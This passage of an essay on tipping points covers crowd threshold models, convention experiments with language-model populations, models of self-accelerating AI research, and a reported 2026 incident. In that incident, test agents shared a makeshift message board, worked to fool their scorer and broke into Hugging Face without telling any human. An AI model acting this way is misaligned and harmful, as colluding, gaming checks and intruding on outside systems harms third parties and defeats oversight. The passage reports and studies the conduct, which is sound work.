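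The tests so far have measured the chance that a copying attempt succeeds. That chance has risen quickly, but R also depends on how many targets there are, what computing costs and how soon defenders remove a copy. Researchers could measure much of this without releasing an agent. Security researchers can survey the internet for exposed servers with suitable processors, cloud companies have records of how long hijacked accounts stay open, and a supervised trial of paid work would show whether an agent can earn enough to pay for its computing.

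## Experiments and incidents with groups of AI agents

A program that copies itself makes a group larger, but a group's behavior can also change while its size stays the same, because its members respond to one another. Sociologists worked out how this could happen in human crowds long before there were groups of AI agents. Their simplest model shows why tests on individuals may not predict what a group will do.

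### Two almost identical crowds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will riot alone. Respectable citizens, who have more to lose from an arrest, have high thresholds.

Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 rioters. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still start, but nobody would join, so the riot would consist of one person. The two crowds would look almost the same in a survey of attitudes. Each new rioter in the first crowd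 brings in exactly one more, so k is 1 until everyone has joined, whereas k is 0 at the first step in the second crowd.

A large crowd depends less on any one person, but it can still be very sensitive to how much its members differ. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the riot stops at about 4 percent of the crowd. If it is 13 points, just enough people have low thresholds to bring in the next ones, and almost everyone riots.

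Copies of one AI model may have nearly equal thresholds. In Granovetter's model, nearly equal thresholds make a cascade hard to start but very fast once it starts.

### How a minority overturns a convention

In 2018, Damon Centola and three colleagues tested a related idea on people. Players met in pairs, and each proposed a name for the same thing. They earned ten cents whenever the two names matched, according to Rufus Pollock's notes on the experiment, *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*. After a group had settled on a name, a committed minority kept using a different one. The minority could win over the rest once it made up about 25 percent of the group.

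A simple model shows how a committed quarter of a group can change the name that everyone uses. Suppose each ordinary player remembers the names that the last five partners used, and uses whichever was more common. If 15 percent of players are committed to a new name, at first fewer than 3 percent of the others will have heard it from at least three of their last five partners. These converts make the new name a little more common, which produces a few more converts, but the process stalls when about 6 percent of ordinary players use it. If 20 percent are committed, the process continues until everyone switches. The critical share in this model is about 16.5 percent. With a memory of 11 partners it is about 24 percent, because a longer memory makes a chance run of the new name less likely to form a majority.

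So the critical share is probably not fixed at 25 percent. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, cite theoretical models that put it anywhere from 10 to 40 percent, and field studies in which minorities of 0.3 percent set off large changes. The tipping point may still be predictable, however. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

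Rufus Pollock objects that the players were paid to agree, whereas someone who adopts a new habit in real life, such as driving an electric car, often has to pay more for it. He also points out that the players may have wanted the ten cents without changing their minds. Both objections matter less for AI agents, since it matters that an agent goes along with a harmful plan even if it does so only for the sake of its score.

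### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues ran this kind of game with groups of 24 copies of a single language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt described its last five rounds and didn't mention a wider group. The team tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and groups of every model settled on one letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter.

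The groups also had preferences that didn't show in a single agent's first choice. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B opened with M 50.8 percent of the time, which is close to even. After playing M and then Q and failing to match each time, an agent went back to M 85 percent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, an agent went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Over many rounds, this difference pulls the group towards M. A test of agents with no history would miss it. A test of single agents with the right histories would find it, as this one did, but it is hard to know which histories a group will produce.

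In a later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a single Llama agent choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". The study also found that chance matters less as groups grow, until the outcome is certain. The group size needed for certainty ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and word pair. A trial with a few dozen agents could therefore miss behaviour that would reliably appear in a deployment of thousands.

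Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to groups that had already settled. The share needed to flip a group ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) to 67 percent (16 in 24, a majority). Under the simple copying rule above, with a memory of five, about four agents in 24 would have been enough in every case. The groups were much easier to push towards the letter they would have favoured anyway, and Llama 3.1 groups placed on the less favoured letter switched without any committed agents. For three of the four models, a flip counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so most of the figures depend on that deadline.

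Because chance affects each run, a critical share has to be defined in terms of probability. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines it as the smallest committed share that flips the group in at least half of 200 runs. *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested populations of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and found that as the population grew, the critical share approached the value calculated by treating each agent as responding to the average of the whole population. Researchers could therefore calculate such a threshold in advance from measurements of how single agents respond, at least for groups that mix freely.

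Stubborn agents can prevent consensus without winning over the others. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), up to 10 percent of the agents refused to change their opinion. The average opinion hardly moved, but the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100 percent to zero for a Llama model, and from 91 to 70 percent for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Ten percent is below the critical share in many of the naming experiments, so the result doesn't rule out tipping at higher shares. But it does suggest that a few compromised agents could stop a group from working even when they are far too few to take it over.

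### How large a group can agree

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) asked how many copies of a model can agree on something arbitrary. Each agent started with a random opinion, A or B, and nothing favoured either option. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' current opinions and chose again. Each agent had about ten turns.

For nearly all the models, a single formula described the choices. Let m be the share holding A minus the share holding B. The probability that an agent chooses A is then

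P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that roughly equals its input near zero and levels off at 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If 60 agents in 100 hold A, then m is 0.2. At β = 0.5, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 55 percent, so the majority tends to shrink. At β = 2, the probability is 69 percent and the majority grows. A small majority m becomes about βm once everyone has chosen again, so β does the job of the multiplication factor, with a critical value of 1.

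Complete agreement needs a higher β. When nearly everyone holds A, an agent still picks B with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this falls below one only if β is more than half the natural logarithm of N. Larger groups therefore need a higher β, but for most of the models β fell as groups grew. Above a critical group size, β is lower than the group needs, and agreement takes impractically long.

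| Model | Critical group size | β needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | – |

De Marzo and colleagues report that the critical size, the largest group of agents that can still agree, grows exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They put the limit for informal human groups at about 200. This is the most direct evidence that ability and numbers can set a threshold together. However, the threshold works in the opposite direction from a critical mass of uranium, because adding agents makes agreement harder.

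The exponential trend is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on a handful of models, and in the table GPT-4o has less than a tenth of the critical size of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements and traced the limit to perception, meaning how well an agent responds to a slight majority in a long list. It measured a majority force of about 7 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for a DeepSeek model, but GPT-4o lost consensus at a smaller group size than the DeepSeek model because its majority force fell below 1 as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models could still count items in long lists, so poor counting alone doesn't explain the failure. If the limit does come from how an agent responds to a long list, a designer might raise it without changing the model by showing each agent a tally instead.

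Two other results from 2026 also count against a simple link with ability. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, populations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted false claims, while populations of a smaller Qwen model and several other models did not. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* found that openly available models mostly failed to agree unless they could communicate with the whole group. Most of them formed smaller agreeing groups when they could message only their neighbours than when they could not send messages at all.

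### A market crash and a break-in

Fast trading programs gave an early example of runaway feedback among deployed machines. On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5 or 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Regulators traced the fall partly to one fund's selling program, which set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Faster programs bought what it sold and traded it back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. These programs were far less capable than current AI agents, and the feedback came from how they interacted. A five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop it. De Marzo and colleagues cite such crashes as a motive for trading curbs, the rules that halt a market when prices move too far.

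The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far more capable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken in the specified way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, where they could leave text for one another.

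METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the store to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board. The number of agents had doubled about every half hour, but only 23 more joined in the next three hours. OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and some broke into Hugging Face to try to learn how it worked.

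At first, about 20 percent of the agents on the board took part in the break-in. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another confirmed it. Within hours, participation passed 90 percent, and in total, about 700 agents joined. The attack ended only after a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

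The jump from 20 to 90 percent looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which agents join because others have joined, but a discovery had also made joining more useful to everyone at once. One agent's recorded reasoning fits the cascade model well: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR had AI agents classify the reasons for joining that 100 agents gave during the peak hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. These labels, which METR didn't have time to check closely, suggest that most of the agents would have had a reason to join even without a crowd. Someone could test this by showing new agents the same discovery while varying how many others seem to be taking part.

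The 90 percent figure also describes a selected group. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the board, and those that did were usually already looking for a way to cheat. Working as a group added more to the agents' abilities than to their intention to cheat. According to METR, they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached even in a very long run, partly because some of them risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. None of the agents told a human, and almost none considered doing so.

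Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, sees no tipping point in any of this. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he blames incompetence, because OpenAI had not properly sealed off the test environment, a routine precaution elsewhere. The psychologist Gary Marcus says in the same article that OpenAI's ordinary safety filters would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had switched those filters off for the test, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

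Crowcroft is right that faulty isolation was a cause, and it was the easiest one to remove. Well-isolated agents have no contact with each other, so nothing can spread among them. But he spoke before METR's findings came out, and faulty isolation doesn't explain why so many agents took part once they could. He also said that the agents got no confidential data, whereas METR reports that they reached private database records and code repositories. OpenAI had erased an earlier board when it wiped the shared store on 6 July, and the next batch of agents started another within a day of beginning work. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators and published in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

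The incident also shows the limits of the laboratory work on group size. Some agents on the board acted as coordinators and handed out assignments, and others followed rules for pausing or vetoing actions. The agents did not try to reach agreement by reading everyone's opinion. De Marzo and colleagues note that human societies outgrew their informal limit by building institutions. These agents built crude ones in four days, so a critical size measured without institutions isn't a safe upper limit on how many agents can work together.

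METR's account also has weaknesses. Three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model made up about 5 percent of the agents involved, and the investigators acknowledge that it made errors and may have been too charitable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removals important to the conclusions were disclosed.

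### Groups that include people

Most deployed agents interact with people as well as with each other. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents in mixed groups and identified three regimes, with people leading the consensus in some groups and agents in others. People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed was an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

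People may also tip into dependence on AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with human skill, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which requires practice and some existing skill. The second represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. Here β is the rate of forgetting and is unrelated to the majority force. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI's ability, K, exceeds human skill, and grows faster when other people are delegating too. People who delegate more practice less, which lowers their skill and makes delegating more attractive.

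When Park and colleagues simulated many people following these rules, average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to less than 0.05 at 0.95. They place the critical value near 0.85, where the curve is steepest and a rise of 0.01 in K lowers skill by about 0.12.

This number comes from the simulation, and nobody has observed it in people. It ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the settings. Without the random variation, simulated people can keep their skills until K reaches 1, though those who start with low skill or heavy delegation can still become dependent. The claim that dependence is nearly irreversible also relies on a setting, the 0.01 in the learning term, which makes relearning from nothing about 25 times slower than learning from half skill.

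Park and colleagues fitted their model's skill equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption in place of delegation to AI. The fit is good, but K appears only in the delegation equation, which this test leaves out. The test therefore can't show whether K has a critical value, or whether that value is 0.85 rather than 0.6.

Another problem is the scale for K, which Park and colleagues calculate by dividing an AI model's exam scores by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago, and people are on course to lose nearly all the skills in question. This doesn't refute Park and colleagues' model, because the loss could take decades. Exam scores may also be a poor measure of how much work people will hand over.

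The evidence that people lose skills is stronger than the evidence for a threshold. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 percent lower than others on an exam without it. They also cite a study in which experienced endoscopists found fewer growths when they went back to working without AI after 12 weeks. In the student experiment, a version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss, although the underlying AI was just as capable.

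## Mathematical models of AI research that speeds itself up

AI companies use their models to help develop the next ones, so the people and AI systems in a laboratory make one another more productive. Several researchers have written equations for this feedback loop. They largely agree on what would make it run away, but not on how strong it is now or could become.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

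Burtsev measures the ability of a research system by how cheaply it completes a fixed set of research tasks. His reproduction number compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder it makes later improvements to find:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity from better AI, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 0.8 percent (a = 0.8), but only half of this gain reaches the next system (χ = 0.5) because some of the AI's ideas fail their tests or wait too long for review. If the same improvement makes further progress 0.5 percent harder (σ = 0.5), R is 0.5 × 0.8/0.5, or 0.8, and the loop is subcritical.

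The threshold isn't tied to a level of AI ability, because none of the three quantities is a level of ability. If the company in the example speeds up its reviews and three quarters of the gain survives, R rises to 1.2, even though its AI is no better. People can remain part of the loop if they check and use the AI's work efficiently. A fully autonomous system can still have a low χ if most of its work turns out to be useless.

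To see what more spending would do, suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path. In Burtsev's model, its lead ξ (xi) then changes at the rate

dξ/dt = v × [χa × ξ(t − τ) − σ × ξ(t)]

where v is the speed of research and τ (tau) is the feedback delay. The first term in the brackets is the extra progress from having better AI, which arrives after the delay. The second is the extra difficulty of working further ahead. More money, staff or computers raise v, which multiplies both terms. Progress speeds up, and the lead grows or shrinks faster, but R stays the same. This is true only of the simplest version of the model. Burtsev notes that computing power can also affect R, for example if a company uses it to test more of its AI's ideas and so raises χ.

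Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R is above 1, and a slow laboratory can be above the threshold without anyone noticing. At the starting research speed and difficulty in Burtsev's simulations, a lead would take about 87 years to double if R were 1.1.

### Delay and infinite growth

Faster research can shorten those 87 years, but only up to a point. A very fast laboratory soon exhausts what its present AI can contribute and has to wait for the next system. Each delay τ then multiplies the lead by R, so the lead grows at a rate of ln R/τ. With a six-month delay, the lead doubles every six months if R is 2 and about every 3.6 years if R is 1.1. The delay limits the pace much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor, and extra spending can't raise that limit unless it shortens the delay.

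The delay also affects whether ability could reach infinity at a finite date, which is how *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into two years, but they wouldn't if every round took at least a week. Ord argues that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time to go around the loop rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, such as when every round takes a month and multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last.

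Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, leave out the delay and work out when ability would become infinite. If ability I grows at a rate of at least c × I^p, with p above 1, it reaches infinity no later than

T = I₀^(1−p) / [c(p − 1)]

where I₀ is the starting level. If I₀ is 1 and c is 0.5 a year, T is 2 years at p = 2 and 20 years at p = 1.1. If p is 1 or less and c stays bounded, ability never becomes infinite. Von Foerster's population curve was very nearly the case p = 2.

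Jafari and colleagues also show how limits on electricity, cooling and data transfer can rule out infinite growth. This is a weak guarantee, because a self-improvement loop could pass every dangerous level of ability before physical limits stopped it.

Jafari and colleagues propose a test that estimates p from a company's records, as the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when ability rises by 1 percent. The result depends on where the ability scale has its zero. Suppose a score grows exponentially, so that p is 1, and has now reached 10. Adding 10 points to every score leaves the growth in points unchanged but raises the measured p at that moment to 2, because 1 percent of 20 is twice as many points as 1 percent of 10. Jafari and colleagues set the zero at a chosen reference date, so a different date could turn a safe result into an alarming one.

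### Progress that runs out

In Burtsev's simulations, ability x runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the present approach to AI. He sets σ = 2/(1 − x), which grows without bound near the limit, so R must eventually fall below 1. The share χ starts at one half and rises towards 1 as ability improves. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at important tasks, at x = 0.5. He places artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance at those tasks, at x = 0.8. The delay is six months. The simulations start in 2026, and without feedback AGI arrives 24 years later, in 2050, a date he took from surveys of experts.

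The scenarios in the table differ only in a. The highest R in each row follows from his formula.

| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
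| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

Burtsev assumed all the parameters, so these are not forecasts. He acknowledges that no direct estimates exist of a, of how χ rises, or of how steeply progress gets harder.

In these scenarios, feedback can bring ASI much sooner even if R stays below the threshold of 1. With smooth scaling, R never exceeds 0.18, yet ASI arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. Crossing the threshold also does not have to cause an abrupt change. The loop stays just subcritical when a is 2.8 and briefly becomes supercritical when a is 2.9, but the arrival dates would be almost the same, because an R barely above 1 has little time to compound before progress gets too hard. In this model, the arrival date depends more on the strength of the feedback over the whole path than on whether R crosses 1.

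A shortage of computing power could slow the later stages without changing R. In one of Burtsev's examples, ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when AGI becomes possible, the remaining fiftyfold increase takes about 16 years. That is longer than the 12 years between AGI and ASI in the weakly supercritical case, so computing power would determine when ASI arrives. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase would take a little over three years.

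### Laboratories that learn from each other

Improvements also pass between laboratories, through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. In a model with two laboratories, each improvement might lead to 0.7 of an improvement at the same laboratory in the next round and 0.4 at the other. Either laboratory would be subcritical alone, but together they would be supercritical, like the connected groups of agents described earlier.

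Suppose each improvement at laboratory A or B leads, in the next round, to 0.7 of an improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. If A makes one improvement, then in the next round A has 0.7 of an improvement and B has 0.4, a total of 1.1. In the round after that, A has 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65 and B has 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.56, a total of 1.21. The total grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so the joint R is 1.1. For any number of laboratories, the joint R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these factors. Total improvements grow by this factor each round once each laboratory's share of them has stopped changing.

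Sharing improvements raises two laboratories' joint R only if the improvements flow both ways. When both laboratories have the same internal factor, the joint R equals that factor plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. For example, if the internal factor is 0.7, and A passes 0.4 to B while B passes 0.1 to A, the joint R is 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.9. If B passes nothing back, the joint R stays at 0.7, because B still benefits from copying A but the two can't sustain each other's progress.

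Burtsev simulated three arrangements of laboratories, again with assumed numbers. In the first, secretive laboratories share little, and the leading one starts with an R of exactly 1. In the second, each laboratory is subcritical on its own, but they share a lot. The sharing laboratories reach AGI after 9.8 years, compared with 10.4 for the secretive ones, despite 20 percent less research effort. They then take 2.8 years to reach ASI, compared with 6.1. In the third, rival blocs put in 20 percent more effort than the secretive laboratories but take a year to absorb each advance. They reach AGI soonest, after 9.0 years, but need another 4.5 to reach ASI.

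### How quickly research gets harder

The best-studied quantity in these models is the return to research, or how much progress extra effort produces. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the supply of computers stayed fixed.

Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, it takes the two researchers three months, and if the one after that needs 18, it takes four researchers four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes one and a half months, three-quarters as long as the first. If every later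 doubling shortens by the same proportion, with no minimum delay, ability would become infinite after eight months.

Forethought defines the return to software research as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return of 1 separates the two cases, which is the same threshold as Burtsev's. Doubling the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so with complete automation a and χ are both 1, σ is the inverse of the return, and R equals the return.

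To estimate the return, Eth and Davidson used records of how fast software improved and how fast the number of researchers grew. Their central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for a standard class of logic problems. These figures leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they measure greater efficiency but not new abilities. Including either kind of progress might double the return. Allowing for both gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing.

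The result depends on these adjustments. The image recognition estimate implies an explosion, but it falls to 0.7 if we apply the same cut for fixed computers and leave out the two upward corrections, which are plausible but rest on judgement. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the return is above or below 1. Even a loop that slows down over time can be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and the return were 0.7, software would still become about 30 times better in the first year.

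Training time is another obstacle, since a new leading model can take months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain might let them cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective computation. By Ord's argument, infinite growth would require training time to shrink rapidly towards zero, but growth could be dangerously fast without that.

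### Computing power as a bottleneck

A million AI researchers may not be much better than a thousand if they all have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power.

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour and one of computing power, both equally important, and AI then multiplies the labour by 100. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2, total research effort rises about thirtyfold. If it is 0.5, effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. When the elasticity is above 1, researchers can work around a shortage of computers. When it is below 1, a self-sustaining explosion would need each discovery to make the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could have started the explosion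 without AI.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the laboratories used more of it per employee. For each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rose by 2.58 percent, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. By this estimate, a shortage of computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

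Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models, instead of raw computing power. Those models grew faster than the price of computing fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

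Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training. Under this assumption, a laboratory could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, and the second estimate depends on that number. The first estimate falls to 0.89, just below the critical value, if the price of computing is calculated differently.

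The choice between the two measures depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. As evidence that they can, Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who estimated that the efficiency of initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many new methods help only at a larger scale, researchers with a fixed supply of computers could run out of useful discoveries sooner than past progress suggests.

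### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the whole loop as it works now, with people still doing much of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. In their formula, R is the product of three numbers:

R = return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress

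Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled. The last number is about 6.5, because multiplying training compute by 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) has come with a rise of about 6.5 ECI points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. R therefore reaches 1 when one extra ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

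Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual rise in productivity from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. They spread this gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and got a rise of about 9 percent per point. Their formula then gives an R of about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold for R to average 1 over those points. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and add that research output rises by less than staff productivity because labour is only one of the inputs.

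The conclusion that the loop is subcritical depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold, Ho and colleagues (2024) threefold, and Anson Ho (2026) tenfold when he includes every stage of training. The table gives the result of Cunningham and colleagues' formula for each estimate, assuming that research inputs triple each year.

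| Yearly progress in algorithms | Return to research | R if staff are 4 times as productive | R if staff are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

One combination of published figures already puts R above 1, but it requires both the highest estimate of progress and a productivity figure that few outsiders would accept. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower R. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

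An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold even with a return of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a METR research note (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

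Naam is more sceptical. He says the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts R between 0.1 and 0.2, and he links his estimate to Cunningham and colleagues' model. With their central values, an R that low would mean that staff productivity rose by only about 30 to 60 percent over the 16 points, rather than quadrupling. Someone who doubted what staff say about their own productivity could therefore use the same model and arrive at Naam's estimate. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

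Cunningham and colleagues estimate an R of 0.56 today, with AI doing part of the work, while Forethought expects 0.5 to 2 after complete automation. The estimates are compatible because they describe different stages, and R could rise as automation proceeds or stay where it is. Based on the available figures, the loop is probably still subcritical, but the figures are too uncertain to show that it is far below the threshold.

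### Partial loops and money

AI may speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free would cut the total by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve holds it back. They also think AI might improve much faster at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than at other work. Runaway progress on easily checked work would not necessarily speed up the rest of the economy.

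Revenue from better AI can strengthen the loop from outside if companies spend it on more computers. As an invented example, if one extra ECI point lets a company spend 5 percent more on computing, the extra training compute adds about 0.33 to the core loop's 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' formula. If computers account for two thirds of research costs, the extra experiments and AI research labour add another 0.22. The total is about 1.1, so a loop that is subcritical in software alone could become supercritical when its revenue is spent on computers.

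This larger loop is slower, because companies have to obtain chips and build data centres, and people outside those companies can interrupt it. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues quote. AI laboratories get most of the money they spend from investors rather than customers, so growth in spending depends partly on what investors expect.

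AI companies hold the most useful missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much these companies spend on running AI for their own research. To learn how far labour can replace computing power, they suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each and compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose surveying managers, who would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

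## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

The equations for the AI research loop contain quantities that only AI companies can measure. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal records at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

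METR published the findings on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and for the efficiency of its training methods, staff numbers, counts of code and internal surveys. The investigators also interviewed about 15 key employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

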